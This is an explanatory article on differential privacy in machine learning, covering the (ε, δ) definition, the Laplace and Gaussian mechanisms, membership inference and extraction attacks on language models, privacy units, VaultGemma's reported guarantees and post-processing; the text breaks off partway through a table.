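# Differential privacy in machine learning: its guarantees and the training methods built on them

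## What differential privacy promises and how noise provides it

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. The computation may be a single statistic, a table of counts or the training of a neural network. The data holder adds enough randomness to the computation that someone who sees the output cannot tell with confidence whether a given person's record was included.

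Researchers in cryptography and databases developed differential privacy in the 2000s, after simpler protections had failed. Hospitals had removed names from medical records, but a researcher still found the records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching them against the voter roll. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) uses this case to show why anonymization is not enough. Publishing only totals also failed, because researchers at the US Census Bureau were able to rebuild individual records from the summary tables of the 2010 census. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the bureau then adopted differential privacy. Google, Apple and Microsoft use it to collect usage statistics, and it is now the standard for training machine-learning models on sensitive data.

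### How training works and how a model leaks its data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss measures how badly the model predicts one example. A language model's loss on a text is high when the model gave low probability to the words that come next. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. The training program takes a group of examples, called a batch, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. One such update is a step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. With a million examples and batches of a thousand, an epoch takes a thousand steps. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a very large general corpus, then fine-tune it with a shorter run on a smaller, more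 specialised dataset.

This procedure does not prevent the finished parameters from retaining information about individual examples. Each step lowers the loss on the examples in the batch, so the model tends to have a somewhat lower loss on texts it trained on than on similar texts it never saw. Membership inference is an attack that uses this gap to guess whether a given example was in the training data. The raw loss is a poor guide because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Stronger attacks therefore train reference models with and without the candidate text and check which group the target model resembles.

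Two rates describe how well such an attack works: the true positive rate, which is the share of members it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members it flags. A claim about a single document requires a low false positive rate, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) points out for language models. An attacker who tests a million non-members at a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags ten thousand of them. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack using a reference model found 19.8% of the members of one dataset at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 9.4% for the best earlier method.

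Pretrained models leak less by this measure. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They scored their attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing). After one epoch the AUC was below 0.7 at every model size. Repetition raised the AUC for a 44-million-parameter model, from 0.620 after one epoch on the full data to 0.744 after two epochs on half of it. In October 2026 the best attack in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that covers every training stage of a language model, reached only 0.68. Because AUC is an average, a low value can hide a few badly exposed examples.

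The other leak is extraction, in which the attacker gets the model to reproduce its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested fourteen books on four commercial models and recovered two entire in-copyright books almost word for word from one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports measurements suggesting that two openly downloadable 70-billion-parameter Llama models memorized most of several books. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract an example and how easily they could detect its membership in the training data, so a defence tuned against one attack may do little about the other. This is a large part of the case for a guarantee that covers every attack at once.

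### The definition

The definition comes from two papers of 2006. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gave the stricter form, with a single parameter ε, under the name ε-indistinguishability. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, added the second parameter, δ. In the notation of today, a mechanism M (a randomized algorithm that takes a dataset and gives an output) is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

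Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The terms mean the following.

- D and D′ are neighbouring datasets, which differ in one privacy unit. For now the unit is one person's record, present in D and absent from D′. The choice of unit has large consequences, and the next section deals with it.
- S is any collection of outputs that somebody might care about. If M releases a count, S could be "every answer above 400". If M trains a language model, S could be "every setting of the parameters for which the model completes this sentence with that name".
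- Pr is the probability over M's own random choices. The datasets are fixed. The definition assumes nothing about how typical the data are, or about what the attacker knows.
- e^ε is the largest factor by which one person's record can multiply the probability of S. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, and the output cannot depend on the data at all. At ε = 0.1 it is about 1.1, at ε = 1 about 2.7, and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000.
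- δ is a small allowance on top, for events so unlikely that a bound on the ratio would be needlessly strict. With δ = 0 the guarantee is "pure" differential privacy.

The condition must hold for every ordered pair, so it also holds with D and D′ swapped. A person's record can therefore neither raise nor lower the probability of an output by much. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the observed output under D and D′. It varies from run to run, which matters when a training run makes thousands of releases.

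Dwork and Roth give a short argument that the randomness is unavoidable. If an algorithm without randomness gives different answers on two datasets, then changing one dataset into the other a single record at a time must change the answer at some step. The datasets before and after that step differ in only one record, but the algorithm gives different answers on them. An attacker who knows all the other records, and knows that the true dataset is one of these two, can determine the remaining record from the answer.

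### Randomized response

The simplest mechanism that satisfies the definition is randomized response, which predates the definition. Social scientists devised it in the 1960s for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

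A respondent whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, because the first coin comes up tails with probability 1/2, which gives a truthful "yes", and both coins come up heads with probability 1/4, which gives a forced one. A respondent whose true answer is "no" says "yes" only after two heads, with probability 1/4. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, and the same calculation for the answer "no" also gives 3. Randomized response is therefore differentially private with δ = 0 and e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

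This gives the respondent a measurable degree of deniability. Suppose an interviewer believes there is a 30% chance that a certain person has cheated in an exam. Hearing "yes" should raise that to about 56%, because the odds triple from 3:7 to 9:7. No single answer can change the odds by more than a factor of three.

The analyst can still estimate how many respondents have cheated. If 300 of 1,000 have, the expected number of "yes" answers is 300 × 3/4 + 700 × 1/4 = 400. To correct for the coins, the analyst doubles the fraction of "yes" answers and subtracts 1/2, which gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 30%. In a survey of this size, the coins alone typically throw the estimate off by about 27 people. The error is this large because every respondent adds noise separately. If the respondents trust someone to collect the true answers and add noise once, to the total, far less noise is enough.

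### Noise scaled to sensitivity

How much noise the total needs depends on how much one person can change it. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues defined the sensitivity of a function f as the largest change in its value between any two neighbouring datasets. A count of the people with some property has sensitivity 1, since adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. Sensitivity depends on the function, not on the particular dataset, so a count has the same sensitivity for a village as for a nation.

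The Laplace mechanism computes f exactly and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero and has density proportional to exp(−|x|/b). The scale b equals Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity. The released value z has density proportional to exp(−|z − f(D)|/b) under D and to exp(−|z − f(D′)|/b) under D′. The distances |z − f(D)| and |z − f(D′)| differ by at most |f(D) − f(D′)|, which is at most Δ. So the ratio of the densities is at most exp(Δ/b) = e^ε for every z, and the mechanism is ε-differentially private.

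Suppose a hospital database holds 412 people with the sickle cell trait. An analyst asks how many people have the trait, then how many people not named X have it. If the hospital answers exactly, with 412 and 411, the analyst learns that X has the trait. Dwork and Roth use this differencing attack to show that large totals are not safe in themselves. If the hospital instead adds Laplace noise with ε = 1 to each answer, the first answer might come out as 415. That value is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely if the true count is 412 as it is if the true count is 411, so it gives only weak evidence about X. The released count is still useful because the noise's magnitude exceeds t times its scale with probability e^−t. The scale here is 1, so the answer lies within 3 of the truth 95% of the time.

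The error does not grow with the size of the database, which makes the method practical for large datasets. For the survey of 1,000 people, a trusted collector who adds Laplace noise at the same ε = ln 3 produces a typical error of 1.3 people, compared with 27 for randomized response. (Typical error here means the standard deviation, which is √2 times b; the 2006 paper mistakenly gives it as b.) Dwork and Roth give a larger example, the frequencies of 10,000 first names in the US census. Each person has one first name, so affects only one count. At ε = 1, there is a 95% probability that none of the 10,000 published frequencies is off by more than about 12, in a country of over 300 million people.

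The Laplace mechanism needs more noise when one person can affect many numbers. If the hospital publishes 10,000 counts, one for each diagnosis, and a single patient could appear in all of them, adding or removing that patient could change the counts by a total of 10,000. The mechanism must then add noise of scale 10,000/ε to every count, which would obscure most of them.

The Gaussian mechanism copes better. It adds noise from the normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve, with standard deviation σ. It measures sensitivity as the straight-line length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squares) where the Laplace mechanism adds up the changes coordinate by coordinate. For 10,000 counts that each move by 1, this length is only 100. The classical rule, which Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) give in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, sets

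σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

and its proof covers values of ε below 1. For a single count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ it asks for σ = 10.6. An exact formula in Steinke (2022), *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, holds for every ε, and shows that about 8.1 is enough. Applied to the 10,000 diagnoses, the exact formula gives noise of about 806 on each count, whereas Laplace noise at the same ε would have a standard deviation of about 28,000. A gradient can have billions of coordinates, all of which one example may touch, so this advantage decides the matter for machine learning. DP-SGD, the standard method for training a neural network privately, adds Gaussian noise to sums of gradients whose length it has capped beforehand.

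Gaussian noise cannot achieve δ = 0. The ratio between two Gaussian densities with different centers keeps growing toward the tails, so for any ε it exceeds e^ε at some outputs. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues calculated how large the noise can get before the ratio exceeds e^ε, which for a count is εσ² − 1/2. They then chose σ so that the noise exceeds this value with probability at most δ.

All of these proofs treat the noise as a real number with infinitely many digits. Computers round, and careless rounding can make some outputs possible under D but impossible under D′, which breaks the guarantee. Ilya Mironov pointed out this problem in the textbook way of sampling Laplace noise.

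### What ε means for an attacker

The definition turns directly into a limit on membership inference. Let D contain the target's record and let D′ lack it. The attacker sees the output and calls out "member" for some outputs and "non-member" for the others. Let S be the set of outputs that lead to "member". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attacker's true positive rate, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false positive rate, and the definition reads

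true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

This holds for any attack, including ones not yet invented, and for an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every other record in the dataset. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal list a companion inequality, which comes from applying the definition to the outputs that the attack labels "non-member". It matters only when ε is large. The table gives the upper limit on the true positive rate from both inequalities together, ignoring the tiny contribution of δ.

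| ε | e^ε | Cap at 1% false positives | Cap at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An ε of 2 is a strong guarantee by this standard. The attack on fine-tuned models that found 19.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate could not reach that rate against a model trained with ε below about 3. At ε = 8, the main inequality caps the true positive rate at 2,981%, which is no limit, and the companion inequality lowers the cap only to 99.97%. An ε of 8 therefore does not by itself show that membership inference against a model is hard.

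Detecting the target may still be hard, because a pair (ε, δ) is only an upper limit, and a mechanism can be much safer than its pair suggests. For example, adding Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 0.65 to a single count satisfies ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The noisy counts with and without the target then follow two bell curves about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the best possible attack finds about 21% of members at a 1% false positive rate. So ε = 8 looks weak partly because a single (ε, δ) pair describes the protection from the noise loosely.

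A large ε also protects against extraction better than the table might suggest. Suppose a nine-digit identity number, chosen at random, appears in one person's record and nowhere else. A model trained without that record would produce the number in one try with probability one in a billion. Including the record at ε = 8 can raise that probability by a factor of about 3,000, to at most about three in a million, plus δ. That increase is tolerable because the starting probability is so small, whereas the same factor would leave almost no protection against an attacker who starts with a 1% chance. The argument holds only if the secret appears within a single privacy unit. A guarantee that covers one document at a time gives no such protection to a famous book that occurs in thousands of documents.

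### Why δ must be so small

The definition does not restrict what a mechanism does within the allowance δ. For example, a mechanism could publish each person's complete record independently with probability δ, and publish nothing else. It would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, the best possible value, because each person's presence changes the probability of any event by at most δ. Yet in a dataset of n people, it would expose δ × n of them on average. With a million people, that is one person if δ = 10⁻⁶ and 0.01 if δ = 10⁻⁸. Karmitsa and colleagues therefore recommend a δ far below 1/n, and Dwork and Roth call values of about 1/n "very dangerous".

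Dwork, McSherry and colleagues had given nearly the same example to justify using a ratio of probabilities in the original definition. Publishing one randomly chosen record always reveals someone's data, even though the output probabilities differ by only 1/n between neighbouring datasets of n records.

Gaussian noise never causes complete exposure, and when its privacy loss exceeds ε, the excess is usually small. The σ of 8.1 that gives ε = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶ also gives ε = 0.75 at a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Because the same noise satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, δ for a Gaussian mechanism is better read as reflecting which pair someone chose to report than as the chance of a disaster. The caution about 1/n still applies, since a reader who sees only one pair cannot tell which kind of mechanism was used.

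### What lies outside the promise

Differential privacy limits what an output reveals because a person took part, but not what it reveals about the world, which can include facts that apply to that person. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that a certain man smokes may then raise his premiums. The study has harmed him, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so it has not violated his privacy under the definition. Similarly, a model trained with a small ε on hospital records may predict a patient's illness quite accurately from the patient's symptoms, whether or not that patient's record was in the training data.

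No useful release can keep the stronger promise that nobody will learn anything about a person from the output. Dwork and Roth give the example of an attacker who believes that everybody has two left feet. Any informative database will change that attacker's beliefs about everyone, whether or not they are in it.

Differential privacy limits how much taking part can add to a person's risk. If a harm that might follow from the release, such as higher premiums or an unwelcome phone call, has probability p without the person's record, its probability with the record is at most e^ε · p + δ. For example, if the chance of harm would be 1% without the record and δ is negligible, then at ε = 0.1 it is at most about 1.1% with it. At ε = 8, the guarantee gives the person almost no protection against that harm.

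## Deciding whose data the guarantee covers

Before choosing ε, a developer has to decide what counts as one unit of data, how neighbouring datasets differ by that unit, and who may see the raw data. Two models with the same ε can protect people to very different degrees if their developers made these decisions differently.

### The privacy unit

In the previous section, each person had one record, but in many datasets a person has many. A shop's data may include many purchases by one customer, and an email archive may include thousands of messages from one employee. The developer can protect each purchase or message separately (event-level or example-level privacy) or protect everything that comes from one person (user-level privacy).

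*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued for comment, illustrates the difference with a coffee stand. The stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. Suppose it publishes the total with Laplace noise of scale 1, which gives ε = 1 for each purchase. An attacker who knows about the other 22 purchases can subtract them and learn the customer's own total to within 3 cups, 95% of the time. The guarantee still holds, because it only hides whether any single purchase took place, and the customer's total covers hundreds of purchases.

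To protect each customer, the stand can keep at most 20 purchases per person. One person can then change the total by at most 20, so Laplace noise of scale 20 gives ε = 1 for each customer. This noise is 20 times as large as the noise needed to protect a single purchase, and the total leaves out 590 cups that the stand sold. A cap that resets every day loses less accuracy but protects only one day's behaviour. Taxi records protected this way would still reveal the address of somebody who takes a taxi home every evening.

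Near and Darais suggest checking a proposed unit by writing down the harm as two hypotheses that an attacker would like to tell apart, such as "fewer than 30 lattes" and "more than 200". The guarantee covers the harm if the datasets that correspond to the two hypotheses are neighbours, and not otherwise. They recommend user-level privacy as the safest default, and consider the unit in many ways more important to real privacy than ε.

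User-level privacy is hard to apply to text. An email that one person writes about another concerns both, so it is unclear whose data it is. A developer who trains on web pages usually does not know who wrote a page, let alone everyone it mentions. Developers of language models therefore tend to use a unit that a program can identify, such as a document or a fixed-length stretch of text. A guarantee for such units is easy to enforce, but one person's information may be spread across many of them.

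### How neighbouring datasets differ

Once the unit is fixed, there are three common ways to define neighbours. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has a unit that the other lacks. Under replace-one, both have the same number of units, and one unit differs in any way. Under zero-out, one dataset has a blank in place of the unit. Zero-out means much the same as add-or-remove, but it keeps the dataset's size constant, which simplifies the analysis of algorithms that depend on it.

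Replace-one is the most demanding of the three, because replacing a unit amounts to removing one and adding another. In a sum of values between −1 and 1, adding or removing a value changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2. Laplace noise of scale 1 therefore gives ε = 1 under add-or-remove and ε = 2 under replace-one, so two companies that add the same noise can report different values of ε. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, treats a replace-one guarantee as about twice as strong as the others at the same ε.

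Whether the factor of two applies depends on the query. A count of people with some property changes by at most 1 under all three relations, so ε is the same for each. In DP-SGD, replacing one example can swap a gradient at the clipping norm for its opposite, so the factor applies.

### Who may see the raw data

In the central model, a trusted party (the curator) collects the true data, runs the mechanism and publishes the output. The guarantee protects people against everyone who sees the output, but not against the curator or a thief who copies the curator's files. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee.

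In the local model, each person adds noise before sending anything, as in randomized response, so nobody needs to trust the collector. An ε of 1.1 therefore limits what the collector learns in the local model, but only what outsiders learn in the central model. The local model gives less accurate counts, and the gap widens as the number of people grows. If the survey in the previous section had a million respondents instead of 1,000, the typical local error would grow from 27 people to about 870, while the central error would stay at 1.3.

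Distributed models are meant to match the accuracy of the central model without a trusted curator. Suppose 10,000 phones each hold a yes-or-no answer, and the total needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8.1, which gave ε = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶ for a count. Each phone can add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.081, because the variances add up and the square root of 10,000 is 100. So little noise barely hides a phone's answer if the server sees its report alone. The phones therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that adds a random mask to each report so that the masks cancel out in the sum. The server learns only the noisy total. If a fifth of the phones drop out after the developer has fixed the noise, the standard deviation of the total noise falls to 7.2 and the guarantee is weaker than planned.

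Federated learning, in which phones compute updates to a shared model and the raw data never leave the device, does not provide differential privacy by itself. An update computed from someone's messages can still reveal a good deal about them. Ponomareva and colleagues advise developers to work out who could see each stage, from the raw data through individual updates and half-trained models to the final parameters and predictions. They say access controls are often the main defence for the early stages, and that differential privacy matters most for the final model and its predictions, which outsiders may see in normal use.

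### Several units at once

A person or a text that spans several units gets a weaker guarantee, and the definition implies how much weaker. Let D₀ be the full dataset, and remove k units one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. Write pᵢ for the probability that the mechanism's output on Dᵢ falls in a set S. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so

p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · p₂ + δ) + δ ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · pₖ + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

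The sum in the last bracket is a geometric series and equals (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). So the guarantee for k units together replaces ε with kε and multiplies δ by that factor. Ponomareva and colleagues use a simpler and looser factor, k · e^(kε). In their example, a model has ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per training example, and a user can contribute up to 20 examples. The guarantee for each user is then ε = 40, with δ near 5 × 10⁻⁶.

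The rule matters for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from the start with DP-SGD and released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025), its technical report, gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ under zero-out. The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 750 English words. Google sampled documents from many sources with different weights, so some entered the training mixture more than once, and a few as many as seven times. It then joined short documents and split long ones to make the sequences. Repeated sequences count as separate units.

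The table applies the group rule to a short text that appears in k sequences. The last column is the limit on membership inference at a 1% false positive rate, calculated as in the previous section.

| Sequences containing the text | ε | δ | Cap on true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.8% |
| 7 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | over 99.99% |
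| 13 | 26 | above 1 | none |

Google reports that it sampled documents fewer than three times for most of its sources, so the second row represents a typical repeated document better than the fourth. At seven copies, the guarantee gives no useful protection against membership inference. A model that had a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the nine-digit identity number from the previous section might now output it about once in 800 attempts. From thirteen copies on, δ exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer limits what the model can reveal.

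Splitting weakens the guarantee further for long documents. A document of 5,000 tokens occupies at least five sequences, so seven copies occupy at least 35. The group rule is pessimistic, though, because it uses only ε and δ and ignores the shape of the noise. For a single Gaussian release with VaultGemma's ε and δ, seven copies would let the best attack find about half the members at a 1% false positive rate, which is poor protection but still some. A training run is more complicated than one release, so its true figure for repeated text would need a separate calculation.

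VaultGemma's δ is about 1/n, where n is the number of training sequences (nearly 13 billion, from 13 trillion tokens). The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, but a δ this large is less worrying with Gaussian noise than with some other mechanisms.

### Extraction tests on VaultGemma

Google tested VaultGemma for memorization by drawing about a million samples uniformly from its training corpora. It gave the model 50 tokens of each sample and checked whether the model's next 50 tokens matched the original. Google found no exact matches and none that differed in 10% or less of the tokens, whereas every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy showed some memorization.

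Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran nearly the same test on texts chosen to be easy to memorize. They used a benchmark of 100-token texts from the Pile, a large public corpus. Each text occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first half has only one continuation there. After filtering, 14,460 texts remained. Given the beginning of each text, VaultGemma reproduced the ending exactly for 7.6% of them. Gemma 2 2B, which has about twice as many parameters and which Google trained on a similar recipe without privacy, did so for 10.9%. With five attempts per text, the rates rose to 9.8% and 13.6%. For 75-token endings, they were 4.3% and 7.8%.

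Both results fit the guarantee. Most texts in a uniform sample occur only once or twice in the training data. A model that never saw such a text has almost no chance of continuing it exactly for 50 tokens, unless the text is predictable. Including the text in one training sequence can raise that chance to at most 7.4 times its original value plus 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so Google should have expected to find almost no exact continuations.

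The texts in the second test are different because they are common. If five web pages contain the same passage and Google's sampling drew each page three times, the passage appears in 15 sequences, too many for the group rule to set any limit. Seven copies alone would probably not explain the result, because the rule still limits the chance of exactly completing a text that nobody could guess to about 2 in 100,000. If Google implemented the training correctly, the 7.6% must consist mostly of texts with more than seven copies, or of partly predictable texts such as licences and boilerplate.

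Diwan and colleagues could not see Google's training data, so they could not count copies of a text there or confirm that it was present at all. One of their examples is still fairly convincing. VaultGemma completed a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string whose second half no model could work out from the first. They also used 200 prompts to request the contact details of people with common first names, and two answers matched details of real people that they found on the web. They do not present this as calibrated evidence of memorization.

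It is harder to judge how much the private training helped with common texts. VaultGemma's rate is about 30% below Gemma 2 2B's, but Gemma 2 2B is larger, and larger models memorize more. VaultGemma is also weaker on Google's own benchmarks. Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size, though Meta trained it on different data, and its rate was 10.7%. The comparison suggests a modest benefit beyond what the guarantee covers. A developer who needs more protection than that should remove duplicates before training, which directly lowers k.

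### Pretraining on public data

Developers rarely train a model privately from scratch. Far more often, they take a model pretrained on web data without privacy protection and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the sensitive data, which greatly improves accuracy. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022, later updated), a critique of this practice, collects the figures for ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Private training from scratch had reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8. With pretraining on 4 billion web images, private fine-tuning reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about as good as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone. Ganesh and colleagues argued in 2023 that pretraining on public data is essential for good private models. According to the survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), they found that private pretraining would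 need substantially more data to do as well.

When only the fine-tuning is differentially private, the guarantee protects the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. Tramèr and colleagues therefore object to calling the resulting model "privacy-preserving". They imagine a company that fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on its users' chat messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹². A user starts typing a sentence about his own phone number, and the model fills in the number correctly. The number came from a document he had sent to the government years before, which ended up in GPT-2's pretraining data. The company could truthfully reply that its guarantee held, but few people in his position would accept that answer. GPT-2 had in fact memorized such a number.

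They argue more broadly that people can still have privacy claims over text that is available to download. People post contact details for one purpose and do not expect a chatbot to repeat them for another. Some material is online without its subjects' knowledge. GPT-2's training data included a transcript of several thousand chat messages on political topics, whose participants probably did not know they had been recorded. In another reported case, a programmer accidentally uploaded the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet, and a coding assistant trained on the upload later gave the key to a stranger, who withdrew money.

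Tramèr and colleagues dispute the reply that the harm came from the original publication and not from the training. They argue that a model can carry a detail from an obscure page to millions of users, much as someone who gathers scattered public facts about a person and posts them together does harm. Another reply is that the guarantee is precise and the company did not lie, so better public education would solve the problem. They doubt this, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy when it covers all the data, and dividing the data into protected and unprotected parts makes it harder. They fear that disappointed users would also lose trust in uses that cover everything, such as the census.

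The second reply seems to me the better one as far as it goes, because a company can state the limits of its guarantee in a sentence. But the criticism of the label is still valid, and Google's VaultGemma team accepted it. They warn that private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, since it does not erase what the model memorized earlier. This is their main argument for private pretraining, which currently produces considerably weaker models. Tramèr and colleagues had already written that private pretraining is not enough either if it protects only single sentences, unless the developer first removes every duplicate of a sensitive fact. VaultGemma's results on repeated text show the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest pretraining on carefully curated sources, or on data whose owners have explicitly agreed to its use.

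Researchers also dispute whether public pretraining would help with truly sensitive data. Many benchmarks use "private" data that closely resemble the public data. Every category in CIFAR-10, a popular set of small images, also appears in ImageNet, and the model CLIP, trained on images from the web, scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without seeing any of its training images. That result would count as ε = 0, but it is weak evidence about learning from medical records. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) notes that fine-tuning works best when the public and private data are similar, but the more similar they are, the less plausible it is that the public data are harmless.

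The evidence since then is mixed. Berrada and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models privately on chest X-rays after public pretraining and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues count this in favour of public pretraining, but note that the study did not include private training from scratch, so the size of the benefit is unclear. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves for a simple network that the error of private fine-tuning grows as the pretraining and fine-tuning data diverge. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* finds that large language models pretrained on general text still do well on private text of a different kind.

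Most large pretrained models are too big to run on a phone, so people who use a privately fine-tuned one have to send their questions to a company's servers and again trust the company with their data. The guarantee protects the people whose data trained the model, but it doesn't cover these questions. Tramèr and colleagues looked at cryptographic ways to hide the questions from the server and judged them several orders of magnitude too slow for large models.

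### What a complete statement contains

In March 2025, NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organizations judge claims like those above. NIST says the revision made the draft's language more precise. The draft arranges the things to check as a pyramid, with ε at the top and the unit of privacy below it. Further down are the correctness of the algorithm, the security of the system, the trust assumptions and the exposure of data during collection. A failure at any level undermines the levels above it.

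*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) lists ε, δ, the unit and the variant of differential privacy as the choices that fix a guarantee's meaning. The variant matters because developers often calculate with another definition of differential privacy and then convert the result to (ε, δ). Near and Darais ask them to publish the original parameters as well, so that others can repeat the conversion with a different δ. Experts on differential privacy interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) also wanted to know the mechanism and its settings, the deployment model, the effect on accuracy and the results of any attacks on the system.

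VaultGemma's report supplies most of this, and the table shows how much a reader needs besides ε.

| Item | VaultGemma |
|---|---|
| ε and δ | At most 2.0 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unit | A 1,024-token sequence, after sampling and packing |
| Neighbouring relation | Zero-out |
| Repeated text | Each repeated sequence is a separate unit |
| Trust model | Central: Google holds the raw text |
| Outside the guarantee | The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which Google built without differential privacy |

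Near and Darais warn that a differentially private release does not reduce the risk from other releases based on the same data. A pretrained model is a release based on every text in its pretraining corpus. If a hospital privately fine-tunes that model on letters that had already leaked onto the web and into the corpus, ε limits only the privacy risk that fine-tuning adds.

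## What can be done with a private result at no further cost

After training, a developer can compress the model, publish it or train it further on other data, and other people can ask it millions of questions, without weakening the guarantee. The same is true of any computation on a private output that does not use the private data again. Researchers call this property immunity to post-processing.

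### The theorem and its proof

Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism, and let f be any function, fixed or randomized, that takes M's output and has no other access to the dataset. Then running M and applying f to the result is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

Suppose first that f is fixed, so the same input always gives the same result. Take neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of final results. Let T be the set of all outputs of M that f maps into S. The final result falls in S exactly when M's output falls in T, so

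Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The middle inequality is the definition of differential privacy applied to T, and it holds because the definition covers every set of outputs.

A randomized f draws a random number w and then behaves like a fixed function. The inequality holds for each value of w, so it also holds for the average over w, with the same ε and δ. Averaging this way requires w to have the same distribution under D and D′. If f had access to the data, that distribution might differ, and the proof would fail.

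### Later attacks and outside knowledge

The function f can be any program, even one that nobody has written yet, and it can have outside information built into it. In *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, a 2025 textbook chapter, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani explain that in the case of the Massachusetts governor, matching the released medical records against the voter roll was post-processing, and that removing names gave no protection against it.

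If the release had been differentially private, the voter roll would have been part of f. The theorem would apply because the roll is the same whether or not the governor's medical record is in the dataset. An attacker might still learn a great deal from the roll itself, but the release would add no more than ε and δ allow. The theorem does not cover outside information computed from the same private records. That information is a second release, and its privacy loss adds to that of the first.

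In *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, Murtagh and Vadhan (2016) prove a result by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath: for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′, post-processing a single noisy answer to the question "D or D′?" can reproduce the output of any (ε, δ)-private mechanism. With probability δ, the answer is correct and marked as certain. Otherwise, it is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 75% at ε = ln 3, as in the survey with two coins, and 88% at ε = 2. So this answer is the worst case, and nobody who sees the mechanism's output can tell D from D′ better than someone who sees the answer.

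Some definitions that look almost the same lack the property. One is probabilistic differential privacy, which requires the privacy loss to exceed ε with probability at most δ. For ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.01, the noisy answer above has the following probabilities.

| Answer | Under D | Under D′ |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly D" | 0.01 | 0 |
| "Probably D" | 0.7425 | 0.2475 |
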